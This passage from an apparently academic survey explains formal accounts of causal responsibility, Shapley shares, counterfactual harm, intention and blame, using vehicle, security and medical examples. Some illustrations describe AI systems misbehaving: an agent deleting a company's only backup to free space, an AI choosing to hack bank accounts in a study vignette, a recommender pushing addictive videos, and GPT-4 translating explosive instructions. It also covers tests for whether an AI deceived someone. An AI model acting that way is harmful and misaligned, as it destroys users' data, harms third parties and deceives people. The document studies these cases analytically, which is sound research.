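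Navaratnarajah and colleagues avoid the problem in another way. They look for bugs by altering pieces of a program and rerunning a failed test. In their model, every piece of code affects the test result directly, so there are no intermediate variables to freeze. Their tool ranked faulty code 16% better than the best comparable tools when all used the same altered programs. However, its score also penalises large edits and edits that break other tests, so the degree of responsibility may account for only part of the improvement.

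### The Shapley value

Degrees of responsibility are not shares. In the 11–0 election they add up to 11/6, and in the 6–5 election to 6. Someone who has to divide a repair bill needs numbers that add up to the right total, and the usual choice is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. It imagines the agents joining a group one at a time and gives each agent its average marginal contribution over all possible orders. For agent i among n agents, the formula is

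share of i = Σ<sub>J</sub> [ |J|! (n − |J| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(J ∪ {i}) − v(J) ]

where the sum runs over every group J that does not include i, and v(J) is the value of the outcome when only the members of J act as they actually did.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies counterfactual reasoning to two autonomous vehicles approaching a snowy crossing. Neither brakes, and they crash. If the first vehicle had braked, it would have failed to stop with probability 0.2, and if the second had braked, it would have failed to stop with probability 0.6.

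| Vehicles that act as they did | What the others do | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Both | – | 1 |
| Only the first | The second brakes, but may slide | 0.6 |
| Only the second | The first brakes, but may slide | 0.2 |
| Neither | Both brake, but may slide | 0.12 |

If the first vehicle joins first, it raises the probability of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6, a contribution of 0.48. If it joins second, it raises the probability from 0.2 to 1, a contribution of 0.8. Its share is the average, 0.64. The second vehicle contributes 0.08 if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins second, so its share is 0.24.

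The shares add up to 0.88, which is exactly the gap between the actual probability of a crash and the lowest one that the vehicles could have achieved. This property is called efficiency. An insurer could divide a loss of $100,000 by charging $64,000 to the first vehicle and $24,000 to the second, and attributing the remaining $12,000 to the snow. But-for reasoning about one vehicle at a time lacks this property. Braking by the first vehicle alone would have cut the probability of a crash by 0.8, and braking by the second alone would have cut it by 0.4, which adds up to 1.2 rather than 0.88.

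These values assume that agents outside the group do whatever makes the bad outcome least likely. The first vehicle has the larger share only because it is better at stopping. If the second vehicle could always stop, its share would rise from 0.24 to 0.6 and the first vehicle's would fall to 0.4. Mu and Najib find it reasonable to hold a more capable agent more responsible, but this also lets an operator reduce its vehicle's share by fitting worse brakes.

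Perfect behaviour is also a demanding baseline. Suppose vehicles on this road normally brake only half the time, independently of each other, and we use that as the baseline instead. The shares then fall to 0.36 and 0.16, and nearly half of the loss is not assigned to anyone.

In a security case, the assumption also applies to the attacker. The unpatched server would not have been breached if either the administrator or the attacker had behaved as well as possible. The value is therefore 1 for the two together and 0 for any smaller group, and each gets a share of one half. An investigator needs another basis, such as intention or a breached duty, to hold the attacker more responsible.

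The Shapley value also does not account for preemption. Billy would have stolen the key if Suzy had not acted, so on his own he contributes as much as she does. The table compares the Shapley value with the degree of responsibility, using Du and Chen's formula for the stolen key.

| Agent | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A voter in the 11–0 election | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| A winning voter in the 6–5 election | 1 | 1/6 |
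| Suzy, who preempts Billy | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Billy | 0 | 1/2 |

An investigator could restore the distinction by treating Billy's failure to decrypt as a fixed fact, which would give Suzy all the responsibility. But that is a modeling choice the investigator has to make, and it does not follow from the Shapley formula. Shah uses the same formula to divide responsibility among the steps of a single AI agent's run.

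*HANSARD* compares how much harm removing the whole group of agents would prevent with how much removing them one at a time would, but does not divide the harm among them. This comparison gives a number near 1 when no agent was decisive alone, and zero or below when each could have prevented the harm.

### Decisions made in sequence

Attackers, defenders and AI agents usually act in turns, and each sees only part of what the others have done. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) extend actual causation to such cases in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. In these processes, several agents act at each time step, the world changes partly at random, and each agent receives only its own observations. They turn such a process into a structural causal model by giving every state, observation and action a variable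 and moving all the randomness into exogenous variables. Other variables represent each agent's information state, which is the information it uses to choose its next action.

The information states matter because agents react to one another. In one example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in either the victim's water or his wine, and chooses the water. An assassin who is watching poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because the victim survives if we hold the poison in the wine fixed and move the antidote there. But the bodyguard could not have saved him, because the assassin would have poisoned the water instead.

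Their own definition works in three steps:

1. Find a minimal set of actions such that changing or fixing them would have prevented the outcome.
2. For each of these actions, check whether the agent would still have had the same information when taking it.
3. If so, the action is part of the cause. If not, it belongs to the contingency, which plays the role of the witness set.

In the example, it would have been enough for the assassin to poison the water, so his action is the only cause.

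Triantafyllou and colleagues also change how responsibility is measured. A common extension of Chockler and Halpern's measure to agents divides the number of an agent's actions in the cause by the total number of actions in the cause and contingency. This can give an agent a lower degree of responsibility for being more persistent. An assassin who would have poisoned the victim's water only once has a degree of 1, but one who would have tried again later if the water were still clean has a degree of 1/2, because preventing the death also requires blocking the second attempt. The new measure leaves an agent's own contingency actions out of the total, so both assassins get 1. It also averages over many causes, whereas the older measure considers only the one that gives the agent its highest degree.

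Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the definitions on 250 games that two agents failed to win, in a card game where they bid cards for prizes against two opponents. Hands ranged from four to eight cards. In the six-card games, the agents make 12 moves in total. In at least half of those games, two or more moves counted as parts of causes under Halpern's definition even though the agent would have had different information. Under the but-for test, three or more such moves counted. Correcting for this and for unnecessarily large combinations of cause and contingency changed the agents' degrees of responsibility. The maximum total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the measure. The corrections enforce requirements that the researchers proposed themselves, so the experiment shows how often the definitions disagree but cannot show which is right.

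The number of causes grows quickly. One five-card game that ended 0–0 had 19 combinations of cause and contingency, and most of the responsibility moved from one agent to the other as the measure included more of these combinations.

*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses Monte Carlo tree search to find causes faster. This method uses earlier trials to decide where to look next. Along each path through the tree, the algorithm picks a time step, an agent and an alternative action, and then either stops or adds another change. Once a set of changes alters the outcome, the algorithm ignores larger sets that contain it, since they cannot be minimal.

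In ten-card games of Euchre, the algorithm found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 simulated steps, while an exhaustive search could take more than 10 billion. This comparison somewhat overstates the algorithm's advantage, because an exhaustive search continues after finding the right answer to confirm it. To first reach the right answer, the algorithm needed at least 30% fewer steps than an exhaustive search of the same tree in several settings, and just over a fifth as many in one.

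Those results assume that the investigator knows the context, including the random factors behind the opponents' moves. When the algorithm inferred the context from the record of the game, it averaged the degrees of responsibility over ten plausible contexts. Its estimates were within 0.25 of the exact degrees in more than 75% of runs, but some remained wrong however long it searched, because a record of the cards played does not show how the opponents would have responded to different cards.

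### How people divide responsibility

People's judgements follow other patterns. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Participants read a story in which a person and an AI system each contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They rated each from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without it. The table shows the average causal ratings from the second and third studies.

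| Story | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person tells the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 82 | 62 |
| The person tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| The AI tells the person to make money by hacking bank accounts | 84 | 56 |
| The AI tells the person to make money, and the person chooses hacking | 93 | 27 |

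When either the person or the AI independently chose hacking, participants considered that party the main cause. When one ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants considered the person the main cause, whether the person gave the order or followed it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI following orders as less autonomous than a person doing the same.

In the first story, participants thought the loss would have been about as unlikely without the person as without the AI, yet they rated the person as more of a cause. Neither formal measure predicts this difference. If both contributions were necessary, the person and the AI each have a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley value of one half.

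The fourth study added the AI's developer, who had either ignored worrying test results or skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer as about as much a cause of the hacking as the user when the user ordered it, or the AI when the AI chose to do it. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but hardly affected the AI's.

In the fifth study, the story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose the hacking, this description lowered the user's causal rating from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing and participants did not have to divide a fixed total. The Shapley value at least predicts the direction of this change, since splitting one of two necessary contributors into two reduces the other's share from 1/2 to 1/3. The degree of responsibility stays at 1, so it does not predict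 the change. A modeller's choice of how many components an AI system has may therefore affect how much responsibility its user seems to bear.

All five studies used variations on one fictional crime, and comparisons between studies involve different groups of participants. Real juries might also judge differently from people filling in a questionnaire.

Earlier research was more favourable to the formal approach. According to Urbaniak and colleagues, Gerstenberg and Lagnado found in 2010 that Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how people allocated responsibility for group outcomes better than competing models did. In *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, Chockler (2016) describes the match with people's judgements as qualitative. These findings could be consistent with the AI studies if people go by how close each contributor came to being decisive when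 the contributors are otherwise alike, but give more weight to autonomy and intention when one is a person and another is a machine.

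## Deciding whether an action was harmful and whether it was intended

A degree of responsibility measures how much an action contributed to an outcome, whether or not the outcome was bad for anyone. To establish harm, an investigator must also compare how the affected person fared with how they would otherwise have fared. Under the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy, an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it.

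Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. In place of "without it" they use a default action, a baseline that the investigator chooses, such as giving no treatment or following standard procedure. Let a be the action taken, ā the default action, x the circumstances that the action cannot affect, y the outcome, and U the person's utility, a number for how well off the person is. The harm is

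h(a, x, y) = Σ<sub>y*</sub> P(Y<sub>ā</sub> = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default action might have produced. Their probabilities come from Pearl's three-step procedure, with the default action as the intervention. The "max" means that only cases where the default would have been better count as harm. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit, and averaging h over the possible outcomes gives the expected harm of an action not yet taken.

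### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Suppose half of patients with a disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues model each patient with three independent yes-or-no facts: whether the patient would survive untreated (probability 0.5), resists treatment 1 (0.4) and is allergic to treatment 2 (0.2). The default action is no treatment, and survival has a utility of 1.

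| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who dies | Patients who resist it and would have died untreated | Allergic patients |
| Survival rate | 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Expected harm (patient dies but would have survived untreated) | 0 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Expected benefit (patient survives but would have died untreated) | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |

For both treatments, benefit minus harm is 0.3, which is also the gain in survival over no treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that the two quantities are always equal. An agent that maximises survival is therefore indifferent between the treatments. Its designer can make it prefer treatment 1 by subtracting λ times the harm from its utility, where λ sets how averse to harm the agent is.

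Penalising risk doesn't have the same effect as penalising harm. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return $80, or make a trade that is certain to add $10. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, however large the penalty, even though it can only help. A harm-averse assistant makes the trade if λ is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, as an assistant that ignores harm would.

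Richens and colleagues also prove that this kind of problem is hard to remove by training. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Their theorem covers a choice between a default action and one alternative, where the best outcome of each is better for the user than the worst outcome of the other. In such cases, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which an agent that maximises the user's expected utility may choose a strictly harmful action. With two alternatives to the default, the same is true for any objective that depends only on circumstances, actions and outcomes, including a reward learned from human feedback. The proofs hold even if the agent retrains after the change, but they assume that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome.

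For example, suppose trainers penalise an agent more for deaths after treatment 2 than for deaths after treatment 1, then move it to a population in which the two treatments have swapped effects. Both survival rates are still 80%, so the agent keeps choosing treatment 1 even after retraining. But treatment 1 now kills 10% of all patients, and those patients would have lived without it.

The theorems show that such changes exist, but not that they are likely. An action is strictly harmful only if some less harmful action is at least as good for the user, so an agent that maximises exactly the user's utility can choose a strictly harmful action only when the two tie for best.

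### Harm as a kind of actual causation

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, start from Halpern's 2015 definition of an actual cause. Their baseline is a default utility, a level of well-being, and not a default action. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- **H1.** The person's actual utility is below the default utility.
- **H2.** Taking this action rather than some alternative caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

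The harm is strict if the action also meets a third condition:

- **H3.** The person would not have been even worse off under that alternative.

The two approaches handle preemption differently in the stolen key example. Let the company's utility be 1 if its key is safe and 0 if someone steals it, and assume that Suzy preempts Billy. If the default is that Suzy doesn't decrypt the key, Billy decrypts it instead, so the formula gives a harm of 0. Richens and colleagues, who discuss a robbery with the same structure, address this with a path-specific version of their formula. It excludes the default action's effect on the second thief, so Billy's decryption stays at 0 and the harm is 1. Beckers and colleagues don't need a special version because the witness set in H2 can hold Billy's decryption at 0.

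Both groups also discuss failing to help. In one example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. Richens and colleagues treat keeping the clubs as the default action, so what Batman did does not differ from the default. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at Robin's utility without clubs, so H1 fails. In both approaches, the verdict depends on the circumstances. A shop clerk harms a customer by withholding clubs the customer has paid for, and a diner in the United States harms a waiter by leaving no tip.

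The two definitions disagree more in other cases:

| Case | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car hits a safety fence, injuring its driver, to avoid a worse crash | No harm compared with doing nothing | Harm, but not strict harm |
| An officer leaves a soldier to drown. An enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier, and another would have done so if the officer had attempted a rescue | No harm | Strict harm |
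| Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve then gives him the same amount | Harm, with Eve's gift held fixed | No harm, unless the default utility is higher than what Bob started with |

In the car's case, the driver could object that the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the obstacle. If the model includes alerting him as an option and he is right that he could have avoided the obstacle, the car's action counts as strict harm under Beckers and colleagues' definition. It also counts as harm under the formula if alerting him is the default action. Either way, the manufacturer and the driver are arguing about which options the car had.

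Beckers and colleagues object that, under the formula, a default action can never count as harmful. If a doctor prescribes a drug according to clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction, the obvious default is what the doctor did, so the harm comes out as zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the default need not be the proper or expected action, and that comparing the prescription with no treatment correctly identifies the harm.

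Another objection is that choosing which causal paths to count lets a modeller tailor the verdict. Richens and colleagues reply that some questions about harm are ambiguous until someone makes that choice. Suppose Alice robs Bob of $1, which stops Eve from robbing him of $2. In a second case, Alice shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The same equations describe both cases, but only the robbery seems harmful. Beckers and colleagues' definition classifies both as harm but not strict harm.

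Richens and colleagues use the drowning soldier as a counterexample to the rival definition. The problem arises from actual causation, because the witness set can fix the other sharpshooter as not firing even though a rescue would have made that sharpshooter fire. The objection is serious, but their own approach avoids the problem only because the modeller chooses not to hold that sharpshooter's behaviour fixed.

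### Estimating harm without seeing the counterfactual

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment 2. The 10% harm figure assumes that allergies are unrelated to whether a patient would survive untreated. If every allergic patient would have died anyway, the harm is zero, and if all of them would have survived untreated, it is 20%. A clinical trial would find the same survival rates in all three cases.

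The rates still limit how large the harm can be. If p<sub>0</sub> is the probability of a good outcome under the default action and p<sub>1</sub> the probability under the action taken, then

max{0, p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>} ≤ expected harm ≤ min{p<sub>0</sub>, 1 − p<sub>1</sub>}

These bounds are most useful when an action makes things worse on average. Suppose 90% of servers keep running without an update and 30% keep running with it. Then between 60% and 70% of all servers fail with the update but would have kept running without it.

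Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, apply this reasoning to the harm an AI system expects to cause. They assume that the system is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision match the effects an observer can measure. An observer who sees such a system choose treatment 2 can infer that it expects to harm at most 20% of patients, but would infer the same if it chose treatment 1. These bounds follow from the paper's definition of harm. The formula printed in the paper instead bounds the probability that both decisions would turn out well. For treatment 2 it gives 30% to 50%, which excludes the true figure of 10%.

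Bellot and colleagues also assume that the observer can measure what the system is trying to achieve. If the system has learned to pursue a different goal, the observer needs to know how closely that goal tracks the measured one. Without this information, the observer cannot infer anything from the system's behaviour about which decision it would prefer in a new environment.

With a stronger assumption, a developer can estimate harm and not just bound it. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study systems that give an expert a shortlist of labels for an image and require the expert to pick one. Such a system does harm when an expert who would have been right alone is wrong with the shortlist. This is certain to happen if the list omits the right label. If the list includes it, the answer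 depends on what one assumes about shorter lists:

| Assumption, for lists that include the right label | Can an experiment check it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shortening the list never turns an expert's right answer into a wrong one | No | Harm equals the share of cases in which the expert is right alone and the list omits the right label |
| Shortening the list never lowers experts' success rate | Yes | Harm is at least that share. It is at most that share plus the share of cases in which the expert is wrong alone and the list includes the right label |

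Both results use only the answers that experts give unaided, so a developer can estimate the harm before deploying the system and limit it by making the lists longer. Under the stronger assumption, Straitouri and colleagues use n test cases to find the shortest acceptable lists. They count the cases in which an expert was right unaided but the list omits the right label, add one, divide by n + 1, and require the result to be no higher than a chosen limit. With 99 cases and a limit of 5%, up to four such cases are acceptable. This guarantees that the harm stays within the limit on average, but not for every set of test cases.

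The test of the method used noisy photographs, with answers from 145 people working unaided and 2,751 people using shortlists. Every system that shortened the list did some harm, and the systems that made people most accurate exceeded the 1% limit on harm. The photographs all came from one benchmark, and the method treats every mistake as equally bad. Under the weaker assumption, the gap between the bounds was often large.

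### Intention

Neither definition of harm considers what the agent was trying to do. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention by asking whether the agent would still have acted the same way if the action had made no difference to a given outcome. Their test uses the agent's own beliefs and utilities, and assumes that the agent maximises expected utility:

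1. Choose the variables that the agent may have wanted to affect.
2. Fix them at the values they would have if the agent took its actual action.
3. Check whether some alternative action is now at least as good for the agent. If it is, and no smaller set of variables gives this result, the agent intended to affect them.

Suppose an AI agent frees disk space by deleting a folder that contains a company's only backup. The agent assigns a utility of 10 to free space and -1 to deleting the folder, and it is indifferent to the backup. Deleting the folder gives it a total of 9, and doing nothing gives it 0. If the space were going to be free anyway, doing nothing would give it 10 and it would leave the folder alone, so it intended to free the space. If the backup were going to disappear anyway, doing nothing would still give it 0 and it would still delete the folder, so losing the backup was a side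 effect.

Whether an outcome counts as intended depends on which alternatives and variables the model includes. For example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her, but compared with another job at the same pay, he intended only to impress her. In a version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop, where it kills one man, and hitting him stops it before it reaches five others. The person intended only the collision if the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, but intended the death if one variable covers both.

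Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner then define the intended outcome as the best one the agent thought possible. A surgeon whose patient dies during a risky operation therefore intended a cure. But Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, point out that the best possible outcome may be outside the agent's control. Suppose a recommender system shows addictive videos to keep people watching, and some users happen to fall asleep with the app running, which gives the system even higher utility. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the system intends only the sleeping users' viewing.

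Ward and colleagues apply the test to particular outcomes in particular circumstances. An agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. They prove that an agent's decision is an actual cause of anything it intentionally causes, at least in the agent's own model of the world. An agent therefore cannot intentionally cause something it believes would happen whatever it did. Suzy may have intended to be the one who got the key, but if she was certain that Billy would otherwise steal it, she did not intentionally cause the theft, a conclusion many people would find too lenient.

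### Testing a language model's intentions

Investigators usually can't inspect an AI system's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test. The investigator changes the situation so that the outcome is guaranteed. If the system then behaves differently, the outcome was part of its reason for acting. Ward and colleagues prove that the test matches their main definition if the system always acts optimally, however the situation changes, and switches its behaviour only for a strict gain.

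This test has been tried on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Because the answer changed once help was on its way, the test implies that GPT-4's first answer was intended to get the user medical help.

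The extra sentence might have changed the answer for some other reason, so the test needs a comparison. Ward and colleagues included one in another demonstration, where they told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". GPT-4 stopped trying once the user said "banana" but kept trying when the user said "apple".

A deeper problem is that the test cannot distinguish a change in the model's reasons from a change in its knowledge or priorities. In another example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it did not intend to teach anyone to make one. Or it may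 have known all along, but given more weight to avoiding harm because of the new wording.

The same difficulty arises in deciding whether an AI deceived someone. Ward and colleagues note that lying traditionally requires an intention to deceive, and that some researchers have dropped this requirement for language models because intention had no clear definition for them. A causal test would guarantee that the user will hold the false belief whatever the AI says, then check whether the AI still makes the false statement. If it does, it probably didn't make the statement in order to mislead the user, and may have been mistaken.

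### Blame and moral responsibility

An agent can deserve blame for something it did not intend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness compares the action taken, a, with an alternative, a′:

blameworthiness = max{0, P(outcome | a) − P(outcome | a′)} × (N − extra cost of a′) / N

The extra cost is zero if the alternative was no more costly. The investigator chooses N, and a larger N gives less weight to cost. If there are several alternatives, the degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any of them gives. Suppose installing a patch would have cut the chance of a breach from 30% to 10% at an extra cost of 2, and N is 10. An administrator who did not install it has a degree of blameworthiness of 0.2 × (1 − 2/10) = 0.16. The probabilities can be those that the administrator should have believed, so failing to read a security warning does not excuse the administrator.

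Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, looks for a definition of moral responsibility that needs only a minimal notion of agency, so that it can apply to current AI systems. Definitions commonly require that the action caused the outcome and that the agent was aware, in some form, of the possible moral consequences. Neither condition requires intention, so the agent that deleted the backup could be responsible for the loss even though the loss was a side effect.

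The causal condition is easy to check in that case, because the backup would still exist if the agent had left the folder alone. Awareness is harder to establish, because the agent may have read a file that identified the folder as the only backup without taking that into account. An investigator could run the agent again with a prominent warning about the backup. If the agent then left the folder alone, it might have missed the information the first time, or the warning might have made it more cautious about something it had already taken into account.

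## Choosing the variables, equations and defaults

Verdicts about causes, responsibility, harm and intention all depend on a model that somebody has to write. In the stolen-key case, the same log entries can support the verdict that Suzy's acts, Billy's acts or no single act was a cause of the theft, depending on which administrator, if either, the modeller assumes preempted the other. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest Billy's better history in the company as one reason to assume that Suzy preempted him, so a personnel file could determine which log entries count as causes.

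Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, hold that blaming one of two rivals in a case of preemption requires a variable whose value depends on which of them caused the outcome. In a shooting, this might be the side of the body the bullet entered. In the key case, it could be the account that ran the decryption program.

They argue that once the modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines the right equations, because each equation describes what an intervention would do. The choice of variables is partly subjective. After a serious road accident, a traffic engineer might blame the design of the road, an educator might blame poor driver training, and a psychologist might blame the driver's recent breakup. Each could build a model that supports their own answer.

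### Variables and their values

No set of variables is uniquely correct, but a bad choice can produce a model that misleads people about the effects of interventions. Halpern and Hitchcock's advice includes the following:

- Give each variable enough values. Soldiers who receive conflicting orders obey the major and not the sergeant. A model whose only values are "march" and "no order" cannot express this rule, so each order needs a third value, for some other command. The same goes for a model of an AI agent that puts its developer's instructions above its user's.
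- Do not use separate variables for logically related events. If one variable records whether Martha said hello and another whether she said it loudly, an intervention could make her say hello loudly without saying hello.
- Do not merge events that could both occur or both fail to occur. Suppose one variable records who decrypted the key, with 1 for Suzy and 0 for Billy. The model then has no way to represent a day when nobody did, so the theft happens whatever the variable's value, and neither person is a cause.
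- Check what the values presuppose. A variable with the values "breached" and "not breached" assumes that the server exists, so the model cannot identify the server's installation as a cause of the breach. Halpern and Hitchcock make this point about a man's birth and his death.

Omitting an arrow from a causal graph can matter as much as omitting a variable. *Algorithmic Accountability in Context* (2021) presents three causal graphs of a crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was distracted. The driver affects the car's path directly in one graph, only through the software in another, and not at all in the third. Anyone who adopts the third graph clears the driver before looking at any evidence about what the driver did. The paper notes that data can refute some causal models but cannot prove one correct, since another model will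 usually fit the same data.

### Ranking possibilities by normality

Even with well-chosen variables, identical equations can describe cases that people judge differently, such as Suzy's decryption of the key and the sandbox that prompts a security team to launch a live exploit at the server the sandbox protects. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore rank "worlds", complete assignments of values to the endogenous variables, by how normal they are. An event then counts as a cause only if the world used to show that the outcome depends on it is at least as normal as the actual world.

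For Suzy's decryption, that world is one in which nobody decrypts the key. If administrators normally leave the master key alone, that world is more normal than what happened, so her decryption remains a cause. For the sandbox, the team launches a live exploit at an unprotected server in that world. This is less normal than what happened, so the sandbox is not a cause of the server's survival.

Ranking worlds by normality can also settle whose failure to patch a server caused a breach. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example, a patient is assigned to one of a hospital's 100 doctors, and none of them treats the patient. Here is their ranking applied to a server that an administrator, a colleague and a managing director could each have patched. A higher rank means a less normal world.

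| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| Nobody has the job of patching, and nobody patches | 0 |
| One person has the job and does it | 1 |
| One person has the job, and nobody patches | 2 |
| One person has the job, but someone else patches | 3 |

If installing the patch was the administrator's job, the actual world has rank 2. The world in which the administrator installs it has rank 1, so the administrator's omission is a cause. The world in which the managing director installs it has rank 3, so the managing director's omission is not a cause.

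Halpern and Hitchcock developed the idea in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), where one event can be more of a cause than another if the world that reveals its effect is more normal. They also use normality rankings to explain disagreements about omissions. Suppose a neighbour does not water a homeowner's flowers, and the flowers die in hot weather. People can accept the same equations for this case but disagree about whether the omission was a cause, because they rank what is normal differently. Someone who denies that omissions are ever causes can rank inaction as always more normal than action, while someone who thinks an omission is a cause only when it breaks a promise can rank watering as normal only for a neighbour who promised to do it.

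This flexibility is also the main objection to the approach. A modeller can reject any claim of causation by ranking the actual world as more normal than every alternative. Suzy's lawyer, for example, could argue that administrators decrypt the master key all the time. The norms can also seem too trivial to determine what causes what. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a professor and an administrative assistant each took a pen from a supply that department policy reserved for assistants. Participants were more likely to say that the professor had caused the resulting shortage. McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, objects that if such policies help determine what causes what, then causation is not an independent feature of reality. She adds that norms can conflict, and that a complete theory would have to explain how to weigh them.

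Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations remain objective. The ranking does not change what would have happened under any intervention, only which of those facts support a claim of actual causation. They consider such claims a specialised tool for assigning responsibility after the event. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) calls the causal model the "objective core of causation". People can also argue rationally about norms. If a seat belt breaks in a crash, a court can ask whether it met the legal strength standard. The reply is most convincing when an investigator reports the equations and the ranking separately, so that a reader who applies a different standard of duty can see how the verdict would change.

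Ranking the worlds also takes work, since the seven yes-or-no variables of the stolen-key model give 128 worlds to compare. Halpern acknowledges that supplying all the equations and a complete ranking may be infeasible with many variables. One way to reduce the work is to state what is typical for each variable and derive the ranking from that.

McDonald proposes a rule about variables instead. Suppose nobody attacks a patched server, and the model contains only the attack, the patch and the server's safety. Halpern's 2015 definition then makes the patch part of a cause of the server's safety. McDonald's rule requires another variable, for whether the patch blocked an attack:

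- blocked = attacked and patched
- safe = blocked or not attacked

An attack now affects the server's safety both directly and through "blocked", which McDonald calls a partially mediating variable. If we hold "blocked" at its actual value of 0, an attack would breach the server. The absence of an attack is therefore a cause by itself, and the patch is no longer part of any cause. We can safely leave out a variable that carries all of one event's influence on another, such as a thrown rock hitting a window.

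To follow the rule, a modeller must know about every partially mediating event, including any that nobody has thought of. McDonald does not intend the rule to settle cases of omission, so an investigator still needs norms to decide whose failure to patch counts as a cause. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* seeks a definition whose verdicts do not vary with the model, but its models still specify which values are defaults.

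### When a new variable reverses the verdict

If one added variable can overturn a verdict, another might restore it. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, proves that this can go on forever, even if each addition preserves all the relations among the existing variables. Here is a security version of his argument, using the 2005 definition:

1. A model contains a patched server that is running, and no attacks. The patch makes no difference, so it is not a cause of the server's running.
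2. The modeller adds a variable for an attack that did not happen but would have brought down an unpatched server. The patch becomes a cause, because the 2005 definition allows us to suppose that the attack happened.
3. The modeller adds a variable for whether the patch blocked that attack. The patch is no longer a cause.
4. The modeller adds a second possible attack, and the patch is a cause again.

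Under the 2015 definition, the patch alternates in the same way between being part of a cause and not being part of one.

Halpern finds the result disconcerting but doubts that it matters much in practice, because unnoticed factors usually matter only in abnormal circumstances. He proves that the alternation stops if any departure from the new variables' actual behaviour would make the world less normal. Adding variables can then turn a single event from a cause into a non-cause, but never the reverse. A combination of events can become a cause and then stop being one, but it cannot become a cause again.

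He admits that this assumption is strong. It suits the possible attacks above, since they normally do not happen. But investigators often add a variable because they have discovered something abnormal, such as a backdoor in the server. A world without the backdoor is more normal than the actual one, so the guarantee does not apply, and adding the variable can turn a non-cause into a cause.

### Why experiments do not settle the equations

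Suppose a router sends each request to one of two servers, and an attacker controls one of them. X is a setting in the user's software, U is a fair coin toss inside the router, and Y is 1 if the request reaches the attacker's server. In one model, Y = U, so the router ignores the setting. In the other, Y = X xor U, which is 1 when X and U differ, so changing the setting reverses which server each coin result selects.

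| Coin toss | Y = U | Y = X xor U, with X = 0 | Y = X xor U, with X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| U = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both models, half of all requests reach the attacker's server whatever the setting is. An experiment that randomizes the setting will produce the same frequencies under either model, even with a million requests.

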